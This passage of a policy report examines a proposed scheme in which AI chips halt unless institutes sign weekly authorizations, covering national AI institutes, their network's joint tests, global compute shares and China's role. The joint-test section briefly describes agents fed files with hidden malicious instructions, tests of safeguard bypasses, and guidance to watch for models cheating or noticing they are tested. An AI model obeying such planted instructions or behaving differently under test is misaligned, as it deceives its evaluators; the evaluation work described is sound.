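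| South Korea | Weak: it runs its own tests, but pre-release access is not known | Fails: the AI Basic Act gives it a research role only | Weak: the science minister controls its designation | Not known: no current figures for staff or budget | Doubtful: both powers can put pressure on its chip companies |
| Singapore | Weak: it develops tests, but access to closed models is not known | Fails: it has a designation and no power to compel | Partial: a university hosts it, but the government pays | Not known: the centre's grant does not show the institute's own resources | Partial: it has ties to both powers, and both could press it |
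| Canada | Weak: it would probably rely on British evidence | Fails: its role is advisory | Weak: it belongs to a government department | Partial: it has five-year funding, but no tested procedure for weekly decisions | Partial: allies might accept it, but China would see a Five Eyes member |
| Australia | Not known: it has had little time to build a record | Fails: it has no power to stop chips | Weak: it belongs to the industry department | Not known: it is too new to judge | Partial: its position is similar to Canada's, with more exposure to Chinese trade pressure |
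| France | Not known: its partners have expertise, but its access to models is unclear | Fails: it coordinates other bodies and has no legal status of its own | Fails: the prime minister's defence and security office helps to run it | Not known: its staff and budget for a signer's work are unclear | Partial: it is less dependent on Washington, but has a national AI developer to protect |
| India | Not known: partners do much of the research | Fails: it is part of a government programme | Weak: the ministry that runs it also promotes the AI industry | Not known: its staff and budget for a signer's work are unclear | Partial: it might reassure developing countries, but China would probably object |

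## The international network of institutes

Most institutes outside Britain and the United States would have to rely on evidence gathered by others to justify a halt. Their governments already belong to a network that exchanges methods and results. Of the existing groups of testers, this network is the closest to the international body that Buterin wanted as a signer. It could hold a key and decide collectively each week whether to sign. Alternatively, national institutes could hold the keys while the network collected evidence, ran common tests and kept everyone on schedule.

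### The Seoul statement and the San Francisco launch

At an AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. Their declaration, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), contains almost no definite promises. It lists steps they might take, such as monitoring safety incidents and sharing information about the risks of particular models "as appropriate".

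The network began work that November at a meeting in San Francisco. Its ten founding members (nine countries and the European Union) were still its only members in July 2026. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself "a forum that brings together technical expertise". It chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance (including shared ways to interpret test results) and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It left out incident monitoring, which had been on the Seoul list, although a signer would need incident reports.

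The US institute became the network's first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet on the launch, the members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. They agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These are sensible qualities, but an official could not use them to decide what level of risk would justify a halt.

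Governments and charities also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. Each donor controlled its own money, and none of it was a budget for the network. The American government's $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025.

### Three joint tests

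The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a way to study testing methods, so the teams used public benchmarks that were too easy to distinguish between the best models.

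On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three teams' scores differed by more than five percentage points, although they had used the same general method. They shared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers from its output and how much reasoning they let it write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

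The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came from differences in method rather than from such an error. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Each score was fair for its method, so the three teams discussed the trade-offs and reported how performance varied with the amount of tuning. The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages, and it did best in English.

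The next exercise covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. The participants tested how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing setups.

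A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human reviewers then checked its verdicts and disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. The most common reason was that a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer found that its detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

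The reviewers were sometimes unsure of their verdicts, and some changed them when they saw the same prompt again. They also had trouble deciding whether a detailed factual account of a crime counts as helping with it. Laws also differed between countries. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian rules, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer described a violation.

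The same nine members tested AI agents in an exercise they published in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest test the network's members had run. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents could use simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment system. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions.

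One agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the other in about 23 percent. Two AI models judged the records and disagreed with the human reviewers 15 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents started on a criminal task and then paused to ask for clarification. The reviewers failed them for partly complying, while some AI judges passed them because they had not finished the task. People also sometimes disagreed with each other about the same record, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

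The UK institute led the cyber part. Together with the European Union's AI Office and the Australian institute, it ran two more models through 119 hacking and programming tasks, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The United States did not take part, but the testers used its institute's version of one of the two benchmarks. On about half of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark, both models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt could have given a misleading picture of their abilities. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed and may have made the models look weaker than they were.

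Even the published report contradicts itself on these results. The statistical analysis found that raising the randomness of the models' output reduced the success of model E and hardly affected model F, but the list of key findings reverses the two. It looks like a simple drafting error, but signers would rely on joint reports written much faster than this one.

### Reaching a common view within a week

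A week is long enough to correct errors like the one in the pilot's mathematics scores, provided that the institutes can see each other's code and records. The pilot's experts met weekly, which would allow only one meeting per authorization under a weekly signing scheme, so signers would need daily contact during a crisis. Agreeing in advance on software, settings and scoring would save more time. The American and British institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, so two institutes with similar methods can produce at least a preliminary answer in that time, but nobody has shown that ten institutes can.

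The reading test is a harder example, because more debugging would not have brought the scores together. If it had measured a dangerous skill and the signers had agreed to halt at a score of 80, only the American institute would have found the model over the limit. The highest score is usually the most informative about what a model can do, since a low one may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions. Signers could agree to act on the highest score that a second institute can reproduce. Requiring a second result would also protect them from a single team that had tuned its instructions too closely to the test questions.

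Two careful institutes could also get different results for the same model by chance. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, whose true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 percent. If the limit were 85 percent, one institute could measure the model above it and another below it.

Disagreement over what counts as harmful is the most serious kind for signers, because a halt would depend on such judgements. In the agent exercise, AI judges differed from human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the records of agents at work. The judges were usually too lenient, so they would be more likely to miss a reason for a halt than to report a false one. AI judges have probably improved since 2025, but human reviewers would still disagree with one another. Before any emergency, signers would have to write definitions and worked examples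 that settle questions such as whether an agent passes if it begins an attack and then stops.

### The renaming and the guidance of July 2026

In early December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took the new role of coordinator. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It also described public trust in AI as vital to adoption.

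The network's change of name can easily be read as a retreat from safety, since the British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names that year. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* reports the network's rebrand alongside the British one. The American attitude had changed. At the 2024 launch Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", as TIME reported. In February 2026 the US institute wanted the network's technical practices to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and promised to advocate for American interests there, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

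A more favourable reading is that the members chose a narrower purpose that they could keep to when politics changed. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, treats the new name as a sign that rigorous assessment is becoming more important. The network's earlier work supports this reading, because all three joint tests studied methods and the members had never agreed to restrict a model. The United States also stayed in the network. It missed the second and third tests, but it attended the July 2025 directors' meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and hosted the one in San Diego.

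The network's publications since the renaming give a clearer idea of its purpose. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed, including that evaluators should state their objectives before they begin and make their work repeatable. Five questions remained open. A signer would need answers to at least two of them: whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm, and which information evaluators should share.

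The network published its first guidance in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test AI for governments and businesses. Much of its advice would have prevented problems in the joint tests. It recommends that evaluators adjust their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, apply the same scoring rules to every model, keep complete records, and check AI judges' scores against people's. It also recommends looking for cheating and for signs that a model has noticed it is being tested.

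The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) leaves out most of what a signer would have to decide. It does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, or propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Loss of control is largely a question of propensity in agents. The network plans to work on agents next, and the guidance allows for later publications on the other subjects.

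The network's narrower purpose explains its record better than a simple retreat does, although its members no longer have the stated aim, which they had in 2024, of interpreting tests together. Their present work is useful to governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they can improve a benchmark without settling that question, whereas a signing scheme would force them to settle it every week. American officials who accept the network as a place to compare methods could leave if its members started voting on whether to stop American data centres, and the technical cooperation might then end.

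### What the network would need to organise the signing

The network's founding documents are statements of intent and do not create an organisation that could hold a signing key. The network acts only through its members. The table compares its arrangements with those of a working scheme. Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in one's own name.

| Feature | What the network has | What a signing scheme would need |
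|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Statements of intent | Binding terms on who signs, when they may refuse and how a halt ends |
| Legal personality | None under its founding documents | An organisation able to own a key, contract with chip makers and defend its decisions in court |
| Secretariat | A coordinating member, which was Britain in 2026 | Permanent staff on duty every week of the year |
| Budget | No common fund in its founding documents | Several years of funding that no single government can cut off |
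| Voting rule | None in its founding documents | A method and deadline for deciding when members disagree or do not answer |
| Duty to share information | Sharing "as appropriate" | A duty to pass on evidence of danger within hours or days |

The network's lack of a voting rule would be the first problem. The network describes its conclusions as consensus, and when members disagree about a point of method, they can list it as an open question. A key holder can't leave a decision open, because the chips stop working if it doesn't sign. If the network needed consensus to sign, any member could block its signature, and if it needed consensus to refuse, any member could force it to sign. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but governments would have to accept being outvoted on a matter of great economic importance. The Seoul leaders promised only to act in line with their own "governance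 frameworks".

A secretariat would be easier to create. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends one to align research, standardise evaluations, secure funding and draft terms of reference. One of its three models is a secretariat that rotates among members. Rotation would spread influence, but a signing scheme would need to keep the same trained people and secure equipment from year to year. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also considers a secretariat, along with joint funding and tiered membership. Tiers might suit a signing scheme, since a small group with strong testing teams could assess the evidence while other members received it. But a halt would hurt countries in the lower tier too, and they might resent having no say in it.

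Staff would be scarce under any of these models. CSIS observed that a small community of government experts already divides its time among the network and several other international bodies on AI. Weekly duties would take the same people away from testing, especially at institutes with only a few dozen staff.

More staff would not help if members withheld evidence from one another. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute on the site of its parent department, ISED, proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and developers. For instance, evaluators could securely send the network's members details of successful attacks on safeguards. This is a workable basis for sharing dangerous findings, but it is advice that any member may ignore. Even a duty to share would not have helped in September 2026, when the British coordinator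 had no test results on Mythos 5.1 to pass on.

The network could more realistically serve the signers without holding a key. Each institute would keep its own key and legal responsibility, while a small secretariat ran a shared alert system, assigned urgent tests and gave every signer the same evidence before the deadline. The evidence would have to include the test records and any dissenting opinions, so that signers could judge the results for themselves. According to the AI Security Institute, a post by the French institute, INESIA, for the Seoul meeting gives advice useful for this work: evaluators with limited resources should first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

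The members could rehearse this role before any chip had a lock. Each week, every institute would privately record whether it would have signed, its reasons and the evidence it had seen, and the group would then compare answers. A year of rehearsals would show which institutes missed deadlines, which lacked access to important models, and how often they disagreed with each other. The US institute would need White House permission to take part candidly, which it might not get after the restrictions of 2026.

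## Countries and chips outside the network

The network's ten members host most of the world's AI chips, mainly because the United States is one of them. Taiwan, which makes nearly all of these chips, and China, which hosts the second-largest share, are not members. Under a signing scheme built on the network, countries outside it that buy chips with the lock could have their data centres stopped by a decision they had no vote in. China makes some of its own chips and could keep them running by leaving out the lock.

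### Where the chips are

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak calculating speed by that of an Nvidia H100. The unit ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and that this total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Nobody keeps a public register of where the chips are, so estimates of national shares depend on the method.

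In April, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75 percent of the total performance of known large clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China. A similar count in May by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, found that Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles, although all three used to lead in traditional supercomputing. Both counts miss unreported clusters. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds.

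Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records. About 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

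Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide, including chips they rent abroad.

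| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | 75% | 15% | Large clusters, by location | Misses unreported clusters, especially Chinese ones |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips delivered since 2022, by location | Smuggled chips may appear in another country's total |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% | Chips, by owner | Leaves out smuggled chips |
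| ChinaTalk, chips acquired through 2025 | Not estimated | 14% | Chips that Chinese developers can use | Plausible range of 9% to 24% |

In a halt, a chip's location and origin matter more than its ownership, because a chip with the lock stops working wherever it is and whoever is renting it. The customs estimate is therefore the most useful of the four. It leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world, including the network's nine other members, and no comparable series divides that share among them.

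Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which counts announced data centres of at least 10 megawatts, projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026. Most of Europe's current capacity is in the Nordic countries. The forecast projects that by 2031 France will have 37 percent of Europe's compute, and Norway and Germany 9 percent each, if developers complete most of their announced projects. Norway belongs to neither the European Union nor the network.

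### Who designs and makes the chips

Nvidia supplies more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. All three American companies rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes almost every leading AI chip. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* estimates that Taiwan made about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. WireScreen sells business data and the estimates are its own, but they fit the other evidence on TSMC.

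| Place | In the network? | Share of AI compute | Part in advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | About 72% of deliveries since 2022 | Designs most of them and makes a few |
| South Korea | Yes | No separate figure | Makes most of the high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Yes | Marginal in 2025 | Supplies materials and factory equipment |
| European Union, including France | Yes | No separate figure, but France was marginal in 2025 | A Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines |
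| United Kingdom | Yes | No separate figure | Home of Arm, which designs processors that work alongside AI chips |
| Singapore, Canada, Australia, Kenya | Yes | No separate figures | Little or none |
| Taiwan | No | No separate figure | Makes about 90% and packages nearly all |
| China | No | About 10% of deliveries since 2022 | Designs and makes its own, in smaller numbers |

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates where companies have their headquarters from where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, for example, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection alone gives a government control. Most AI chips come from companies headquartered in the United States and are made in Taiwan. If both governments required the lock, almost every new AI chip made outside China would have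 it.

Taiwan's government might have no place in a treaty that included China, because Beijing claims the island and opposes its membership of international bodies. American chip designers could avoid this diplomatic problem by ordering the lock from their Taiwanese manufacturers under ordinary contracts. Taiwan's own data centres would then depend on signatures from a group that its government could not join, even though Taiwanese factories had built the lock into the chips.

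### Buyers without a key

Kenya is the network's only African member, but it does not appear to have an AI safety institute. The president's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the San Francisco launch (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Kenya later took part in the joint tests, including the one that covered Kiswahili. It was still working on an AI policy in September 2026, when officials and academics met at Daystar University to discuss AI's growing capabilities and risks (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

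A Kenyan signer would have to start almost from nothing. In July 2026 an AI centre at JKUAT (2026), a Kenyan university, joined a UN-supported network for developing AI skills, but the centre's job is training. Kenya's strength is in diplomacy, and in December 2025 it led the adoption of the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. That experience might help it argue for African interests in treaty negotiations, but a presidential envoy could not explain to a court or a foreign government why a model was dangerous enough to justify a halt.

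No other African country belongs to the network, and neither does any country in Latin America. Few of these countries have large AI data centres, but a halt would still affect them, because their companies and public services use AI models that run on American-owned chips elsewhere. A Brazilian hospital might lose a diagnostic tool because three foreign institutes declined to sign, and Brazil's health ministry would have no right even to see the evidence. This is a strong objection to the scheme on grounds of fairness, but a weaker practical one, because these countries couldn't easily escape the scheme by buying enough chips without the lock.

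The Gulf states could buy chips from outside the network, since they have the money and both American and Chinese suppliers want their business. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than twice the capacity expected in all of Europe by the end of 2026. Such plans may shrink, and Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. But a Gulf government spending tens of billions of dollars would ask who could switch off its campus. If it had no signing key, it might buy some Chinese chips as insurance, even if they were slower and cost more to run.

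India would face a similar choice, and so would Malaysia, where foreign companies have built large data centres. The signers would give up little by letting buyers see their evidence and appeal for exemptions for hospitals, but device-independence rules out exemptions for individual chips. The signers could instead allow older hardware without the lock to serve essential services during a halt, though each chip left running would make the cut in computing power smaller.

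### China's supply of its own chips

ChinaTalk's middle estimates of the compute available to China are about 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese manufacturers, 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 1,026,000 from renting abroad. The estimate for legal imports is the firmest because it rests on sales that chip companies reported, while ChinaTalk calls the one for renting the most uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

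A halt would therefore reach only part of China's AI compute. The chips that Chinese developers rent are mostly foreign products in foreign data centres. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Future servers of this kind would carry the lock, so a halt could stop about a third of the compute that Chinese developers now use, without Beijing's consent.

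Only the Chinese government could require a lock on chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined performance of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with the performance of 23 million H100s, so Huawei would supply less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower type of memory that a Chinese company can produce in quantity, and about a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles or smugglers. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep Huawei's manufacturing partner from using the most advanced chip-printing machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three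 to four years until at least 2030.

These limits have not changed Beijing's direction. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year, as the government pushed Chinese hardware. A foreign lock on imported chips would give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer domestic ones. The export controls have helped by keeping the number of Chinese chips small, but they have also done harm by making it a national goal to produce chips that no foreign government can influence.

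### The largest cut a halt could achieve

If a share *u* of the world's AI compute runs on chips without the lock, a halt can cut the total by at most 1 − *u*. Buterin's lower goal of a 90 percent cut therefore allows at most 10 percent of compute outside the scheme, and his upper goal of 99 percent allows at most 1 percent. The table applies this limit to ChinaTalk's figures, with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and starts from the assumption that every chip outside China has the lock.

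| Chips that keep running | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips only | 0.90 million | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Every chip inside China | 1.82 million | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Every chip inside China, at the top of each estimated range | 3.02 million | 15.1% | 84.9% |
| Every chip inside China, plus a tenth of all others | 3.63 million | 18.2% | 81.8% |

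A halt without China could barely reach 90 percent, and only if nearly all other chips had the lock. No row comes near 99 percent. The second row is the most realistic for the scheme's early years, because the foreign chips already in China were made without a lock. Epoch AI's customs estimate of about 10 percent leads to the same borderline result. The third row is pessimistic because it adds the high ends of three separate ranges.

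The cut would also shrink during a long halt, because Chinese factories would keep making chips. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would add about 1.76 million H100-equivalents in two years, almost 9 percent of the 20 million in the table. The effect would be smaller now, since Nvidia's expected 2026 output alone exceeds that total. Against a world stock of 43 million, the same production would reduce the cut by about four percentage points.

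A figure of 90 percent can also be falsely reassuring about the remaining 10 percent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the network's first joint test, on about 16,000 H100s. The chips inside China have, on paper, more than 100 times as much compute as that. They are spread over many sites, and even the Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). But a developer with a small share of these chips could train a powerful model while the rest of the world waited.

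During a halt, almost all of the compute still running would be Chinese. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but a halt would leave it with only the older chips that lack the lock, and almost nothing once those had retired. An American signer and the president would both know this every week. Even with firm evidence of danger, Washington might refuse to allow a halt that would mainly give China one or two years to catch up.

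### China's AI Safety and Development Association

China's nearest equivalent to an institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. It opened in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, where it was listed in an official list of events as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. Its stated role is to speak and work with foreign AI security researchers on China's behalf. Its Chinese name means "research network", which is a more accurate description than "association".

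Several existing institutions founded the China AI Development and Safety Association. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised its first event (*“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified most of the members as government-linked bodies doing work similar to that of the American and British institutes.

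The UK institute has its own testers, a government budget and agreements with developers. The Chinese association mainly gives its members a common voice abroad, and they keep their own staff and laboratories. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) attributes the association's creation to leading experts and describes substantial obstacles to its work at home. The association has the state's approval, since it represents China, but Chinese officials could direct or replace it more easily than they could a ministry. As a signer, it would fail the tests of authority and independence.

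The association may not remain China's main representative on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation proposed by China will replace it as China's main body for international work on AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes many of the domestic rules for AI. A treaty that gave China a key would therefore do better to name the Chinese state and let it choose the body that holds the key.

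The association has had some contact with foreign counterparts. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the association's announcement as the most notable Chinese contribution there, apart from a delegation led by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer drew more foreign visitors than before, which gave the association a chance to meet them. No Chinese body took part in the network's three joint tests.

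China is outside the network partly because of timing. It did not sign the Seoul statement, and its association opened three months after the network began running. Since then the obstacle has probably been political. Britain, which coordinates the network, would risk losing the US as a member if it invited China, given the US institute's stance toward Chinese AI.

### Arguments over giving China a key

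The first argument for a Chinese signer comes from the borderline figures above. If Beijing held a key, it could accept the lock on chips from Huawei and smaller Chinese manufacturers, and a halt could then come much closer to 99 percent. An American president would also find a halt easier to tolerate if Chinese data centres stopped in the same week. Beijing would have less reason to offer chips without the lock to the Gulf states. Its testers could also contribute evidence on Chinese models before their release, which no other signer now has.

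Critics fear that the United States or China could then stop the other's AI industry. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might refuse to sign until American ships withdrew, or Washington might refuse until China lifted a blockade. The usual reply is that, with device-independent signatures, a government that refused to sign would stop its own chips too.

The reply is sound, but it assumes that both sides would lose about the same amount. A halt would stop roughly seven times as much compute in the United States as in China. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Beijing could therefore threaten a halt while risking less. A universal lock would favour China for now, though its advantage would shrink if Chinese industry came to depend more on AI.

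Chips without the lock would weaken the reply further, because each government would suspect the other of keeping a reserve of them and outsiders could hardly disprove this. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 6.5 percent of the world total by ChinaTalk's calculation. China would have the same worry about the United States, where most of the world's older chips are, and about the American military. Satellites can show large data centres, as they did at Horinger, but the two governments would need inspections on the ground to learn which chips were inside. Neither has offered to allow them.

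American politics is a further obstacle. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and many American officials see compute as an advantage to protect. They would object to giving China a veto over it, and to giving a Chinese signer detailed evidence that a new model could attack power grids. Without such evidence, a Chinese signer could not tell whether a call to halt was honest or a trick, and would have good reason to keep signing authorizations.

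China could instead put its own lock on its chips, controlled by Chinese signers, and promise to stop them whenever the other countries stopped theirs. Neither rival could then halt the other's chips, but most of the assurance would be lost, because either could break its promise after the other had stopped. A joint lock is harder to negotiate, but it is the only version in which each side can see that stopping its own chips also stops the other's.

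Meanwhile, the network could invite the Chinese association to a joint test of open-weight models. This would reveal no secrets, because anyone can download the models. Even a small test would show whether Chinese and American testers could agree on a score.

The argument for approaching China is stronger now than it will be later. Huawei's output is small, and a third of its chips still depend on foreign memory, so China has something to gain from a deal that gave it legal access to better chips that carry the lock. Once China's factories can supply its own developers, it will have much less reason to accept such a deal.

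## Choosing the signers and the number of signatures required

Whether or not China takes part, the governments behind an authorization scheme would have to agree on who may sign, how many signatures the chips need and how long each authorization lasts. Rules that make accidental halts rare usually make a deliberate halt harder too, and one government may reject the signers that another trusts most.

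### Who may sign

Published proposals name a wide range of possible signers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security system for chips that could let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set the rules. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have several parties approve large training runs under an agreement among the states that produce advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie begin with major states and blocs, which have the leverage to insist on a key, and suggest that smaller states could share one. They also think some multinational companies might be powerful enough to negotiate a vote. But a company that owns or rents out chips would lose money every week of a halt, so its signature would be weak evidence that the world was safe.

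Giving one government several keys would not help either. Aarne and Petrie consider dividing a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect the state to make them vote together. Officials in Washington have steered even the US institute's publications, so the White House would probably also control a second American key held by another agency. It is therefore safer to require signatures from several governments than from several organisations that may belong to the same one.

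The closest existing model for a signer that belongs to no government is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and will publish an annual assessment of existing research. A panel like this could hold a signing key if a treaty gave it full-time staff, access to unreleased models and a procedure for deciding within days.

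The vote on the UN panel was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and a related UN forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest, even though members serve in a personal capacity. Britain urged the panel to publish how it would handle disagreements, and those rules would matter far more if the panel could stop data centres.

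### How many signatures the chips need

Under a k-of-n rule, any k signers can keep the chips running, and any n − k + 1 can halt them by refusing to sign. Under a 7-of-10 rule, for example, seven signatures keep the chips running and four refusals stop them. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other unless the scheme adds signers.

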